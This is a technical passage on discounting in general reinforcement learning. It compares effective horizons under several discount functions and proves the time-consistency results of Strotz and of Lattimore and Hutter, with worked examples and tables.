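The simplest discount functions count some rewards fully and ignore the rest. With a constant horizon of $H$ steps, the weights are

$$\gamma_t^k = 1 \text{ if } t-k < H, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The discount weights sum to $H$, and $H-h$ of that total remains after $h$ steps, so the effective horizon is $(1-\varepsilon)H$, rounded up, whatever the agent's age. Agents are usually given a fixed horizon to limit computation. A chess program, for instance, can't search to the end of the game, so it looks a fixed number of moves ahead and uses a rough estimate of the position's value in place of the remaining rewards.

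With a fixed lifetime, the cut-off stays at one step $m$ instead of moving with the agent:

$$\gamma_t^k = 1 \text{ if } t \le m, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The total weight left at age $k$ is $m-k+1$, and the effective horizon is $(1-\varepsilon)(m-k+1)$, rounded up. If $m = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent looks 990 steps ahead at step 1 but only 99 steps ahead at step 901. These weights suit a task with a known end, such as the fisher's when two days of the season remain.

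Lattimore and Hutter object that a fixed lifetime $m$ has to be known in advance and makes asymptotic analysis meaningless, since one can't ask whether an agent eventually behaves well if nothing counts after step $m$. In the discounted version of his model, Hutter treated the effective horizon as the analogue of $m$. He also warned that letting the cut-off grow with the agent's age $k$, for example as $m = k^2$, can lead to very poor performance.

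### Geometric weights

Geometric discounting is the most common choice in reinforcement learning. Its weights are

$$\gamma_t^k = g^t \quad \text{with } 0 < g < 1$$

One argument for it is that an agent may die. If it has a chance of $1-g$ of dying at each step and receives nothing afterwards, a reward $d$ steps away reaches it with probability $g^d$. Geometric weights also match a fixed rate of interest: at 5% per step, a payment of 1 at the next step is worth $1/1.05$, or about 0.95, today. The mathematics is also easy, since the tail is a geometric series:

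$$\Gamma_k = g^k + g^{k+1} + \dots = \frac{g^k}{1-g}$$

Dividing two tails gives

$$\frac{\Gamma_{k+h}}{\Gamma_k} = g^h \le \varepsilon \quad\text{when}\quad h \ge \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{\ln g}$$

The formula does not depend on the age $k$, so the effective horizon is constant. With $g = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives 458.2, so the agent looks 459 steps ahead. With $\varepsilon = 1/2$, it looks 69 steps ahead. Hutter says an agent with $g = 0.95$ will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. This fits the horizon of 14 steps for $\varepsilon = 1/2$, although the agent needs 90 steps to cover 99% of the weight.

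A designer who chooses $g$ therefore also chooses a time scale, and for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. In Hutter's example, five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

Weights that fall faster than geometric weights also have a bounded effective horizon. If each weight is at most $\lambda$ times the one before, for some fixed $\lambda$ below 1, then starting the tail $h$ steps later multiplies it by at most $\lambda^h$. The effective horizon therefore never exceeds $\ln\varepsilon/\ln\lambda$, rounded up. Kim and Lee use a bound of this kind to extend their results from geometric weights to other time-consistent weights that fall faster.

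### Hyperbolic weights and the problem of infinite totals

Hyperbolic weights fall steeply at first and then more and more slowly:

$$\gamma_t^k = \frac{1}{\bigl(1+\kappa(t-k)\bigr)^{\beta}} \quad \text{with } \kappa > 0 \text{ and } \beta \ge 1$$

A smaller $\kappa$ makes the agent more far-sighted. These weights are mainly meant to describe people, since some experiments suggest that a day's delay bothers people more when the reward is close than when it is a year away. With $\kappa = 1$ per day and $\beta = 1$, delaying a reward from today to tomorrow halves its weight, while delaying it from day 365 to day 366 reduces its weight by only about 0.3%. Geometric weights would shrink by the same proportion in both cases.

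The standard version has $\beta = 1$, and its weights sum to infinity. For $\kappa = 1$ they are $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \tfrac14, \dots$, the harmonic series. The sum grows slowly, passing 10 after 12,367 terms and 20 after about 272 million. Every tail also sums to infinity, so the ratio in the definition of the effective horizon is undefined.

An agent can still use such weights if the environment's rewards shrink fast enough. Lattimore and Hutter require the expected remaining value to go to zero uniformly over all policies. Environments in which no reward at step $t$ can exceed $1/t$ meet this condition, because the weighted rewards are then at most roughly $1/t^2$, which has a finite sum. Rewards can also go to zero too slowly. If an agent can earn $1/\ln t$ at each step, the weighted rewards shrink roughly as $1/(t \ln t)$, and their sum is infinite.

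The other remedy is to raise the exponent. Any $\beta$ above 1 gives a finite total in every environment. Replacing the sum by an integral gives a tail of

$$\Gamma_{k+h}^k \approx \frac{(1+\kappa h)^{1-\beta}}{\kappa(\beta-1)}$$

Dividing by the same expression with $h = 0$ leaves $(1+\kappa h)^{1-\beta}$, and setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives

$$H_k(\varepsilon) \approx \frac{\varepsilon^{-1/(\beta-1)} - 1}{\kappa}$$

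This horizon doesn't depend on age, because the weights are sliding. For $\beta = 2$, $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the horizon is about 9,900 steps. The integral is a good approximation when $\kappa$ is small, but for $\kappa = 1$ it gives 99 steps, whereas summing the weights gives 61.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest using a $\beta$ just above 1 instead, which behaves much like the standard version. This solves the mathematical problem but leaves much of the weight in the very distant future. With $\beta = 1.01$ and $\kappa = 1$, even the half-weight horizon is about $10^{30}$ steps.

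The extreme case is to give every reward the weight 1. The sum of these weights is also infinite, so this choice needs the same condition on the environment. Legg and Hutter defend it by arguing that the environment can do the discounting, either by giving smaller rewards for late success or by including the risks of waiting. This allows more complicated preferences over time than a list of weights does, but the designer loses direct control over how short-sighted the agent is.

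### Power weights and a horizon that grows with age

Power discounting gives each time step a fixed weight:

$$\gamma_t^k = t^{-\beta} \quad \text{with } \beta > 1$$

Hutter uses a close relative of the case $\beta = 2$ that allows an exact calculation. Its weights are

$$\gamma_t = \frac{1}{t(t+1)} = \frac1t - \frac1{t+1}$$

In the tail from step $k$ on, each subtracted term cancels against the next term, which leaves $\Gamma_k = 1/k$. Therefore

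$$\frac{\Gamma_{k+h}}{\Gamma_k} = \frac{k}{k+h} \le \varepsilon \quad\text{when}\quad h \ge k\left(\frac1\varepsilon - 1\right)$$

The agent's effective horizon equals its age in steps when $\varepsilon = 1/2$, and is 99 times its age when $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

For general $\beta$, an integral gives the tail $\Gamma_k \approx k^{1-\beta}/(\beta-1)$, and the same steps lead to

$$H_k(\varepsilon) \approx k\left(\varepsilon^{-1/(\beta-1)} - 1\right)$$

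So the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age for every $\beta$, but the ratio depends on $\beta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the horizon is about 99 times the agent's age for $\beta = 2$ and 9 times for $\beta = 3$.

The formula resembles the one for hyperbolic weights because the two discounts are closely related. At age $k$, a power discounter values a reward $d$ steps away, relative to an immediate one, at

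$$\frac{(k+d)^{-\beta}}{k^{-\beta}} = \frac{1}{(1+d/k)^{\beta}}$$

This is a hyperbolic weight with $\kappa = 1/k$, so a power discounter behaves at each moment like a hyperbolic discounter, but its $\kappa$ falls as it gets older. This is exactly the change needed to make it keep to its plans, which a hyperbolic discounter with a fixed $\kappa$ may not do.

Hutter, and later Lattimore and Hutter, recommend power weights because nobody has to choose a time scale for the agent in advance. After a million steps, a geometric agent with $g = 0.99$ still looks 459 steps ahead, while a power discounter with $\beta = 2$ looks about 99 million steps ahead. One can interpret power weights, like geometric ones, as chances of survival. For $\beta = 2$, the chance of dying before the next step is 75% at age 1 but only about 2% at age 100.

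The exponent still matters a great deal when it is close to 1. For $\beta = 1.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the horizon is about $2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$ times the agent's age. An agent that took a billion steps per second would need more than a thousand times the present age of the universe to reach the half-weight horizon it had at its first step. Such an agent is extremely far-sighted from the start, and its horizon grows as it ages.

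Hutter also defines a quasi-horizon, $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$, which is the total weight divided by the weight of the current reward. If the weights are survival chances, this is the expected number of steps the agent has left, including the current one. For geometric weights with $g = 0.99$ it is 100, close to the half-weight horizon of 69. For power weights with $\beta = 1.01$ it is only about 100 times the agent's age, compared with $2^{100}$ times for the half-weight horizon. The two measures differ so much for power weights because a tiny chance of surviving for an extremely long time adds a great deal to the expected number of steps.

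A horizon can grow even faster. Weights of $1/(t\ln^2 t)$, starting at step 2, have a finite sum, and those from step $k$ onwards add up to about $1/\ln k$. The half-weight horizon therefore grows roughly as the square of the agent's age.

### Between geometric and power weights

Leike's thesis includes a case in which the horizon grows, but more slowly than the agent's age. He calls it subgeometric discounting:

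$$\gamma_t = \frac{e^{-\sqrt t}}{\sqrt t}$$

The integral of this function from $k$ to infinity is exactly $2e^{-\sqrt k}$, which is close to the tail sum $\Gamma_k$. The condition for the effective horizon becomes

$$\frac{\Gamma_{k+h}}{\Gamma_k} \approx e^{\sqrt k - \sqrt{k+h}} \le \varepsilon \quad\text{when}\quad \sqrt{k+h} \ge \sqrt k + \ln\frac1\varepsilon$$

Squaring both sides and subtracting $k$ gives

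$$H_k(\varepsilon) \approx 2\sqrt k\,\ln\frac1\varepsilon + \left(\ln\frac1\varepsilon\right)^2$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent looks about 113 steps ahead at age 100 and about 942 steps ahead at age 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in age lengthens its horizon only about eightfold.

The thesis omits the factor 2 from the first term of this formula, although the factor follows from the thesis's own expression for the tail. At age 100, the printed version gives about 67 steps, which leaves out about 5% of the weight instead of 1%.

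### Effective horizon, lifetime and planning depth

Papers on these agents often use "horizon" to mean the effective horizon, the lifetime or the planning depth. The effective horizon depends only on the discount weights. The lifetime is the number of steps for which the agent interacts with its environment. The planning depth is the number of steps that a planning algorithm looks ahead, and it usually depends on the available computing time.

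An agent's lifetime, effective horizon and planning depth can differ widely. For their 2017 simulations, Lamont and colleagues list a "horizon" of 10 for geometric and hyperbolic weights and 7 for power weights, but these are planning depths. Their runs lasted 200 steps, so an agent with $g = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would have a lifetime of 200, an effective horizon of 459 and a planning depth of 10. Its effective horizon would extend past the end of the run, and its planner would not look far enough ahead to consider most of the rewards within the run.

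A planner that stops after $D$ steps in effect gives every later reward zero weight. This adds a sliding cut-off to the chosen discount, and the tail sums measure how much weight is lost. At a depth of 10, the cut-off removes only 0.1% of the total for geometric weights with $g = 0.5$, but 35% with $g = 0.9$ and 90% with $g = 0.99$. For power weights with $\beta = 1.01$, the value that Lamont and colleagues used, a planner of depth 7 covers less than 0.1% of the total at age 100.

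The cut-off also hides infinite totals. Lamont and colleagues ran hyperbolic weights with $\beta = 1$, whose sum is infinite, but this causes no difficulty in the simulation because the planner adds up only ten of them.

Some agents need to know the effective horizon. A Thompson sampling agent, for example, picks one candidate environment at random according to its beliefs, acts for one effective horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. In AIXIjs, Aslanides uses the planning depth instead, because the exact horizon is hard to compute for general discount functions and is usually much longer than the depth the planner can reach. This substitution makes the simulation feasible, but the theorems about these agents assume the full effective horizon.

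### The discount functions compared

The last two columns of the table give the effective horizon in steps for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, with $H = 100$, $m = 1{,}000$, $g = 0.99$, $\kappa = 0.01$, and $\beta = 2$ for both the hyperbolic and the power weights. Horizons marked "≈" come from the integral approximations.

| Discount function | Weight $\gamma_t^k$ | Finite total? | Effective horizon at age $k$ | At age 100 | At age 1,000 |
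|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant horizon | 1 if $t-k<H$, else 0 | Yes | $(1-\varepsilon)H$ | 99 | 99 |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if $t\le m$, else 0 | Yes | $(1-\varepsilon)(m-k+1)$ | 892 | 1 |
| Geometric | $g^t$ | Yes | $\ln\varepsilon/\ln g$ | 459 | 459 |
| Hyperbolic, $\beta=1$ | $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$ | No | Undefined | – | – |
| Hyperbolic, $\beta>1$ | $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))^\beta$ | Yes | ≈ $(\varepsilon^{-1/(\beta-1)}-1)/\kappa$ | ≈ 9,900 | ≈ 9,900 |
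| Subgeometric | $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ | Yes | ≈ $2\sqrt k\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)+(\ln(1/\varepsilon))^2$ | ≈ 113 | ≈ 312 |
| Power | $t^{-\beta}$ | Yes | ≈ $k(\varepsilon^{-1/(\beta-1)}-1)$ | ≈ 9,900 | ≈ 99,000 |
| No discounting | 1 | No | Undefined | – | – |

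## Time consistency: when an agent keeps to its plan

Some discount functions make an agent abandon a plan just because time has passed. Suppose an agent can have 100 dollars on day 31 or 110 dollars on day 32, and it doesn't have to choose until day 31. It has hyperbolic weights with $\kappa = 1$ per day and $\beta = 1$, so it divides a payment $d$ days away by $1+d$.

| Agent's age | Value of 100 dollars on day 31 | Value of 110 dollars on day 32 |
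|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 100/31 ≈ 3.23 | 110/32 ≈ 3.44 |
| Day 22 | 100/10 = 10 | 110/11 = 10 |
| Day 31 | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 |

On day 1 the agent plans to wait for the larger payment. On day 22 it is indifferent, and from day 23 it prefers the smaller one, which is a preference reversal. Lattimore and Hutter use the same two payments as an example of the way many people choose.

The reversal happens because an extra day's wait reduces a reward's weight by a smaller proportion when the reward is further away. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) point out in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that with these weights an extra day multiplies a reward's weight by 1/2 at the start but by 10/11 after nine days. The agent prefers to wait for the 110 dollars only if this factor is above 100/110, which is also 10/11. With geometric weights the factor is $g$ at every delay, so the agent always prefers the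 110 dollars if $g$ is above 10/11 and always prefers the 100 dollars if $g$ is below it.

A reversal can leave an agent worse off than if it had never made a plan. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which an agent can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise at the next step for −16, and enjoy the benefits one step later for +30. The hyperbolic weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so at the start the whole plan is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$, more than the 0 for going home. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth $-16 + 15 = -1$, so it goes home without using the membership. At the start, that outcome was worth −1, the least of its three options.

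### The definition

A discount matrix is time-consistent if the agent's optimal behaviour never depends on which age's weights it uses. More exactly, for any environment, any two ages $j$ and $k$, and any history $h_{<t}$ with $t \ge j$ and $t \ge k$, the policies that are optimal from $h_{<t}$ onwards under the weights of age $j$ must be the same as those optimal under the weights of age $k$. This definition follows the 2011 version of Lattimore and Hutter's paper, which compares only decisions that are still ahead at both ages.

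The property has to hold in every environment because an inconsistent agent may well keep to its plan in a particular one. If the later payment in the first example were 300 dollars, the hyperbolic agent would value it at 150 on day 31 and would still wait. A simulation can therefore show that a discount is inconsistent, but showing that it is consistent requires a proof, however many runs finish without a reversal.

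The definition also separates a change of preference from a response to new information. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), the first paper to analyse the problem, asked whether a person would keep to a plan if everything turned out as expected. In general reinforcement learning the question also covers surprises, because a policy gives an action after every possible history. The fisher who sails to the outer bank plans to use the net if herring are running and the line if cod are. Putting the net away at the sight of cod is part of that plan. The fisher would reverse the plan by finding cod and then preferring the net.

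The same applies to an agent that learns, because the Bayesian mixture $\xi$ is itself an environment. If AIξ has consistent weights, a policy optimal at the first step remains optimal however much the agent's beliefs change, because the policy already accounts for everything the agent might learn.

### The characterisation theorem

Lattimore and Hutter found a simple test for consistency. A discount matrix is time-consistent if and only if, for each age $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k > 0$ such that

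$$\gamma_t^k = \alpha_k\,\gamma_t^1 \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

At every age, the agent's discount weights for the remaining steps must be a rescaled copy of the weights it gave those steps at the start.

One direction of the proof is short. Let $R_i$ be the expected reward at step $i$ when the agent follows some policy from history $h_{<t}$, with $t \ge k$. If the condition holds, then the policy's value at age $k$ is

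$$\sum_{i=t}^{\infty}\gamma_i^k R_i = \alpha_k \sum_{i=t}^{\infty}\gamma_i^1 R_i$$

At any age $k$, each policy's value is its value under the first step's weights times a positive number that is the same for all policies. The ranking of policies is therefore the same at every age.

For the other direction, suppose the matrix is time-consistent. Consider an environment in which the agent's actions before step $k$ have no effect. At step $k$ it chooses between a reward of $r_1$ at step $t_1$ and a reward of $r_2$ at a later step $t_2$, and all other rewards are zero.

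First, a weight can't be zero at one age and positive at the other. If $\gamma_t^1$ were positive and $\gamma_t^k$ zero, the agent could face a choice between a reward of 1 at step $t$ and no reward. At age 1 it would strictly prefer the reward, but at age $k$ it would be indifferent, so different policies would be optimal at the two ages. The same argument works with the ages swapped.

Now take two steps at which the weights are positive. Under the weights of age 1, the earlier reward is better if

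$$\frac{r_1}{r_2} > \frac{\gamma_{t_2}^1}{\gamma_{t_1}^1}$$

and under the weights of age $k$ it is better if

$$\frac{r_1}{r_2} > \frac{\gamma_{t_2}^k}{\gamma_{t_1}^k}$$

If the two ratios of weights differed, one could choose rewards whose ratio $r_1/r_2$ lies between them, and the agent would prefer one reward at age 1 and the other at age $k$. In the first example the ratios of weights are 31/32 on day 1 and 1/2 on day 31, and 100/110 lies between them. A time-consistent matrix allows no such reversal, so the ratios must be equal. Rearranging gives

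$$\frac{\gamma_{t_1}^k}{\gamma_{t_1}^1} = \frac{\gamma_{t_2}^k}{\gamma_{t_2}^1}$$

This holds for every pair of steps with positive weights, so the quotient has one common value, $\alpha_k$. If all the weights from step $k$ onwards are zero, any positive $\alpha_k$ works.

The 2013 paper's version of this proof has a small gap. It sets the later reward to 1, so if the weights increase with time, the earlier reward must exceed the permitted maximum of 1. Scaling both rewards down fixes this, because only their ratio matters.

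The theorem shows that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment, however complicated or random, if it never reverses a choice between two dated rewards and never starts or stops caring about one. It also shows that Leike's convention of one fixed weight per time step covers every time-consistent agent. Rescaling all the weights of one age doesn't affect behaviour, so every $\alpha_k$ can be set to 1, which gives each time step a single weight that applies at every age.

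### Strotz's result

Most economic models use a sliding discount. Write $w_d$ for its weight at delay $d$. At age 2 the reward of step $t$ has weight $w_{t-2}$, and at age 1 it has weight $w_{t-1}$. If the discount is also time-consistent, the theorem requires

$$w_{t-2} = \alpha_2\, w_{t-1} \quad \text{for all } t \ge 2$$

Each weight is therefore $1/\alpha_2$ times the one before. Setting $g = 1/\alpha_2$ gives $w_d = w_0\,g^d$, which is geometric discounting, or no discounting if $g = 1$.

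Strotz reached this result in 1955 for continuous time. He imagined a person who plans how to consume a fixed stock of goods over a period and reconsiders the plan as time passes. The best plan spreads consumption so that a little more of it would add the same discounted well-being at every date. Strotz showed that the person will confirm the original plan only if the weight on future well-being falls at a constant percentage rate. In his example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 has to be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

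A person who discounts hyperbolically may not keep to a plan. Suppose someone has 33 kilograms of food for three days, and well-being is the logarithm of the amount eaten, so the best plan divides the food in proportion to the weights given to each day. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan on the first day is to eat 18, 9 and 6 kilograms. On the second day, 15 kilograms are left and the weights for the remaining two days are 1 and 1/2, so the person eats 10 kilograms instead of the planned 9 and leaves 5 instead of 6. Strotz called such people spendthrifts. With geometric weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the plan would stay the same, because the ratio between the weights for the last two days is 2 to 1 on both the first and second days.

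Among sliding discounts, where a date's weight depends only on how far away it is, only geometric discounting is time-consistent. Later writers often leave out this condition when they state Strotz's result, but Strotz himself distinguished these weights from ones that depend on the date itself. A person might value champagne on 26 September because the date is only a week away, or because it is a birthday. In the second case, the weight doesn't change as the day approaches.

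### Consistent discounts that are not geometric

The power weights $t^{-\beta}$ don't depend on the agent's age $k$, so the theorem's condition holds with $\alpha_k = 1$. Fixed-lifetime discounting is consistent for the same reason. A constant horizon violates the condition because a reward $H$ steps away has weight 0 now and weight 1 at the next step.

The choice between 100 dollars on day 31 and 110 dollars on day 32 shows how power discounting differs from hyperbolic discounting. On day 1, power weights with $\beta = 2$ and hyperbolic weights with $\kappa = 1$ and $\beta = 2$ are identical, and both agents prefer the 110 dollars. When day 31 comes, the hyperbolic agent multiplies the later payment by 1/4 and takes the 100 dollars. The power discounter multiplies the later payment by $(31/32)^2$, or about 0.94, which values it at about 103 dollars, so the agent waits.

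Geometric weights can be inconsistent if the discount factor changes with the agent's age. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent whose factor drops from 0.95 at step 0 to 0.75 at step 1. The agent can have a reward of 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At step 0 these are worth 85.7 and 89.6, so it plans to wait for the larger reward. At step 1 they are worth 56.3 and 46.4, so it prefers the smaller one.

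*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) distinguishes consistency from two properties that people often confuse with it. Preferences are stationary if, at any moment, the choice between two dated payments depends only on their sizes and the time between them, not on how far away they both are. Preferences are time-invariant if they depend only on delays from the present, as with a sliding discount. Halevy proves that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Strotz's result is the case in which time invariance and consistency imply stationarity.

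| Discount | Time-invariant | Stationary | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, constant factor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geometric, factor changes with age | No | Yes | No |
| Hyperbolic | Yes | No | No |
| Constant horizon, $H \ge 2$ | Yes | No | No |
| Power | No | No | Yes |
| Fixed lifetime | No | No | Yes |

The distinction affects how to interpret experiments on people. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, 34 of 36 subjects switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as both delays shortened. This is strong evidence against stationarity, but it is evidence of inconsistency only if people's preferences are also time-invariant, which Halevy tested. He asked students to choose between a payment now and a slightly different one a week later, and between payments four and five weeks away. Four weeks later, he asked them to choose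 again between an immediate payment and one a week later. More than half of the 117 students in the main analysis were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of these had stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students did have stationary preferences, so a hyperbolic discount can't explain why they changed their minds.

Consistency also makes planning easier, because it allows an agent to work out values one step at a time. If the weights are positive and the value $U_k$ is measured in units of the current reward, then for a fixed sequence of rewards

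$$U_k = r_k + \frac{\gamma_{k+1}}{\gamma_k}\,U_{k+1}$$

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms rely on this relation, the Bellman recursion. Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, trace it to a property they call multiplicativity, which requires the weight for a long delay to be the product of the weights for its parts. Hyperbolic weights with $\kappa = \beta = 1$ lack this property, since a two-day delay has weight 1/3 but two successive one-day delays give $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$. Power weights have it, but the factor $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k$ changes from step to step. The best action in a given state may then depend on the date, so an algorithm that stores one action per state is no longer enough.

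A designer who wants the shape of hyperbolic weights without preference reversals can tie the weights to dates, so that the reward of step $t$ has weight $1/(1+\kappa(t-1))$ whatever the agent's current age. Moghimi and colleagues do this with a policy that depends on time. Their agents did better, including on Atari games, than agents trained with an earlier method that used hyperbolic weights and a single unchanging policy. But such an agent does not model a person who gives in to temptation, because its preferences never reverse.

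### An agent that never collects

The loss from inconsistency can be as large as the rewards allow. In an example by Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward grows the longer it waits. The reward is $t/(t+1)$ at step $t$, so it is 1/2 at step 1 and 2/3 at step 2. The agent receives no reward while it waits or after it has collected.

Suppose the agent has a constant horizon of 2, so it counts the current reward and the next one equally and ignores the rest. At step 1 it can collect 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. At step 2 it can collect 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next step, so it waits again. Because the next reward is always a little larger, the agent always plans to collect at the next step but never does, and its total reward is zero.

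This agent follows the naive policy. At each step it takes the action that is optimal under that step's discount weights, as if its later selves would keep to the plan. An agent that foresaw its own behaviour could avoid this problem, for example by following a subgame-perfect policy.

A longer horizon doesn't help. An agent with a horizon of a million steps always plans to collect at the last step within its horizon, which is always 999,999 steps away, so it never collects. An agent with a horizon of 1 counts only the current reward, so it collects 1/2 at once and, in this environment, does better than every agent with a longer constant horizon.

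A geometric agent stops and collects. At step $t$ it prefers to wait one more step only if

$$g\,\frac{t+1}{t+2} > \frac{t}{t+1}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad g > 1 - \frac{1}{(t+1)^2}$$

The right-hand side rises towards 1, so for any $g$ below 1 the agent eventually reaches a step where waiting is no longer better. With $g = 0.9$ it collects 3/4 at step 3, and with $g = 0.999$ it collects 31/32 at step 31. In each case, it had planned from the beginning to stop at that step.

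The environment resembles the button that gives a reward of $1 - 1/t$, for which no policy is optimal under equal weights. But here the constant-horizon agent has an optimal plan at every step, and it gets no reward because it keeps replacing that plan.

An agent with an inconsistent discount can still keep to its plan. Faced with the same growing rewards, a hyperbolic agent with $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\beta = 1$ plans at step 1 to collect at step 10, keeps that plan at every step in between, and then collects 10/11. But people and agents with smoothly falling weights can also procrastinate for ever. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes a smoker with non-exponential discounting who keeps reconsidering when to quit and never does.

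Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs with a constant horizon rarely seem to have serious trouble, presumably because few games reward delay in this way. Lamont and colleagues later looked for this kind of procrastination in simulations.

### Nearly consistent discounts

A constant horizon is very inconsistent, because at every step a reward that previously had no weight gets full weight. Geometric weights that a computer stores with rounding errors are also inconsistent, strictly speaking, but Lattimore and Hutter's continuity theorem shows that such tiny errors cannot have the same effect.

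To measure inconsistency, add up how much the weights change from one age to the next:

$$\Delta_{k,k+1} = \sum_{i=k+1}^{\infty}\left|\gamma_i^k - \gamma_i^{k+1}\right|$$

The loss from inconsistency is the value of the agent's original plan minus the value of the naive policy, both measured with the first step's weights and without dividing by their total. Choose any $\varepsilon \ge 0$, and let $t$ be the first step from which no policy can expect to gain more than $\varepsilon$ under those weights. Such a step always exists if $\varepsilon$ is positive. The theorem gives the bound

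$$V_1^{*} - V_1^{\text{naive}} \;\le\; \varepsilon + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\Delta_{k,k+1}$$

The proof follows the loss from one age to the next. Suppose the agent has followed the naive policy up to step $k$. Let $L_k$ be the value, under the weights of age $k$, that it loses because its later selves won't keep to the plan it has now. Keeping to the plan and following the naive policy lead to the same action at step $k$, and their expected rewards differ by at most 1 at each later step. Using the weights of age $k+1$ instead therefore changes the difference in value by at most $\Delta_{k,k+1}$. Under these new weights, the plan made at age $k+1$ is at least as good as the one made at age $k$, so

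$$L_k \le \Delta_{k,k+1} + L_{k+1}$$

Applying this repeatedly from step 1 gives the sum in the theorem plus a last term, $L_t$. The published proof replaces $L_t$ by $\varepsilon$, although $\varepsilon$ refers to the weights of step 1 and $L_t$ to those of step $t$. One can repair this without changing the bound by writing the weights of step $t$ as those of step 1 plus the changes in between, then regrouping the terms. This bound is tighter than the one in the 2011 version, which had an extra term for the distance between the first and last sets of weights.

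The bound is tiny for rounding errors. If a computer stores the weights $0.99^t$ with an error of at most one part in a billion, and the errors differ at every age, the loss is at most about 0.00002, compared with a total weight of 99.

The bound depends on how one scales the weights, even though the agent's behaviour doesn't. If one writes geometric discounting as $g^{t-k}$, the weights change by a total of 1 at each step, and the bound soon becomes useless. If one writes it as $g^t$, the weights don't change and the bound is zero. One should therefore rescale the weights at each age to match those of neighbouring ages as closely as possible before applying the theorem.

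No better bound of the same form is possible in general. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that ignores the current reward and gives full weight to every later reward up to a deadline. The agent can enter a branch that gives a reward of almost 1 at every step until the deadline, and these rewards are slightly higher if it enters later. Since it gives no weight to the reward it misses by waiting one more step, it always puts off entering. If the deadline leaves ten rewarded steps, its original plan has a value of 9.9, but what it actually does has a value of 0 under its original weights, while the bound is 10.02. The example relies on a very unusual discount, so it doesn't show that ordinary discounts come close to the bound.

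### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

The theorem's most useful application is to planning with limited computing time. Suppose an agent has a consistent discount with one fixed weight $\gamma_t$ per step but can only look $N$ steps ahead, counting the current one. In effect it uses the weights

$$\tilde\gamma_t^k = \gamma_t \text{ if } t-k < N, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

This truncated discount is formally inconsistent, because at each new step one more reward comes into view. From age $k$ to age $k+1$ the only relevant change is that the reward of step $k+N$ goes from weight 0 to weight $\gamma_{k+N}$, so $\Delta_{k,k+1} = \gamma_{k+N}$. At step 1 the agent gives no weight to anything after step $N$, so one can take $\varepsilon = 0$ and $t = N+1$. The bound on the loss is then

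$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\gamma_{k+N} = \gamma_{N+1} + \gamma_{N+2} + \dots + \gamma_{2N}$$

Lattimore and Hutter's paper gives slightly different limits for this sum, but the conclusion is the same. If the weights have a finite total, the sum goes to zero as $N$ grows, so a deep enough search makes the loss as small as one likes. Truncation was already known to do little harm to a single decision. The theorem shows that the errors also don't build up badly when the agent replans at every step.

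This guarantee no longer holds if the weights don't have a finite total. Truncating the undiscounted weights $1, 1, 1, \dots$, which are consistent, gives a constant horizon. The bound is then $N$, the largest possible loss, and the example with growing rewards shows that no depth is enough. With geometric weights and $g = 0.9$, even a depth of 2 is enough in that environment. The agent waits at steps 1 and 2 and collects 3/4 at step 3, as it would with unlimited foresight.

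The bound above limits the loss computed with the truncated weights. A designer usually cares about the loss under the full discount, which also counts rewards beyond the planner's horizon. Those rewards add at most the tail $\Gamma_{N+1}$ to the loss. The table gives the resulting upper limit on the loss at step 1, as a share of the total weight.

| Weights | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
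| Geometric, $g = 0.5$ | 0.2% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| Geometric, $g = 0.9$ | 58% | 1.0% | below 0.001% |
| Geometric, $g = 0.99$ | 99% | 84% | 1.3% |
| Power-like, $1/(t(t+1))$ | 13% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

These are worst cases over all environments, and the actual loss can be much smaller. In the example with growing rewards, with $g = 0.9$ and a depth of 2, the limit is 96% but the actual loss is zero. The table still shows when the theorem's guarantee is useful. Lamont and colleagues used a planning depth of 10 for geometric weights, which guarantees nearly optimal behaviour for $g = 0.5$ and almost nothing for $g = 0.99$.

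For the power-like weights, the table's reassuring results apply only to the agent's value at step 1, when most of the weight is on the first few rewards. The effective horizon grows with age while the planning depth stays the same. At age 100, a planner of depth 10 misses 91% of the remaining weight, and the upper limit on the loss from then on is 98%. To keep the same guarantee throughout its life, the agent would have to increase its planning depth in proportion to its age.

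## What an agent can do when its preferences will change

An agent with an inconsistent discount can prepare for changes in its preferences if it can predict them. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a recovering alcoholic who becomes short-sighted in the evenings and so pours the alcohol away in the morning.

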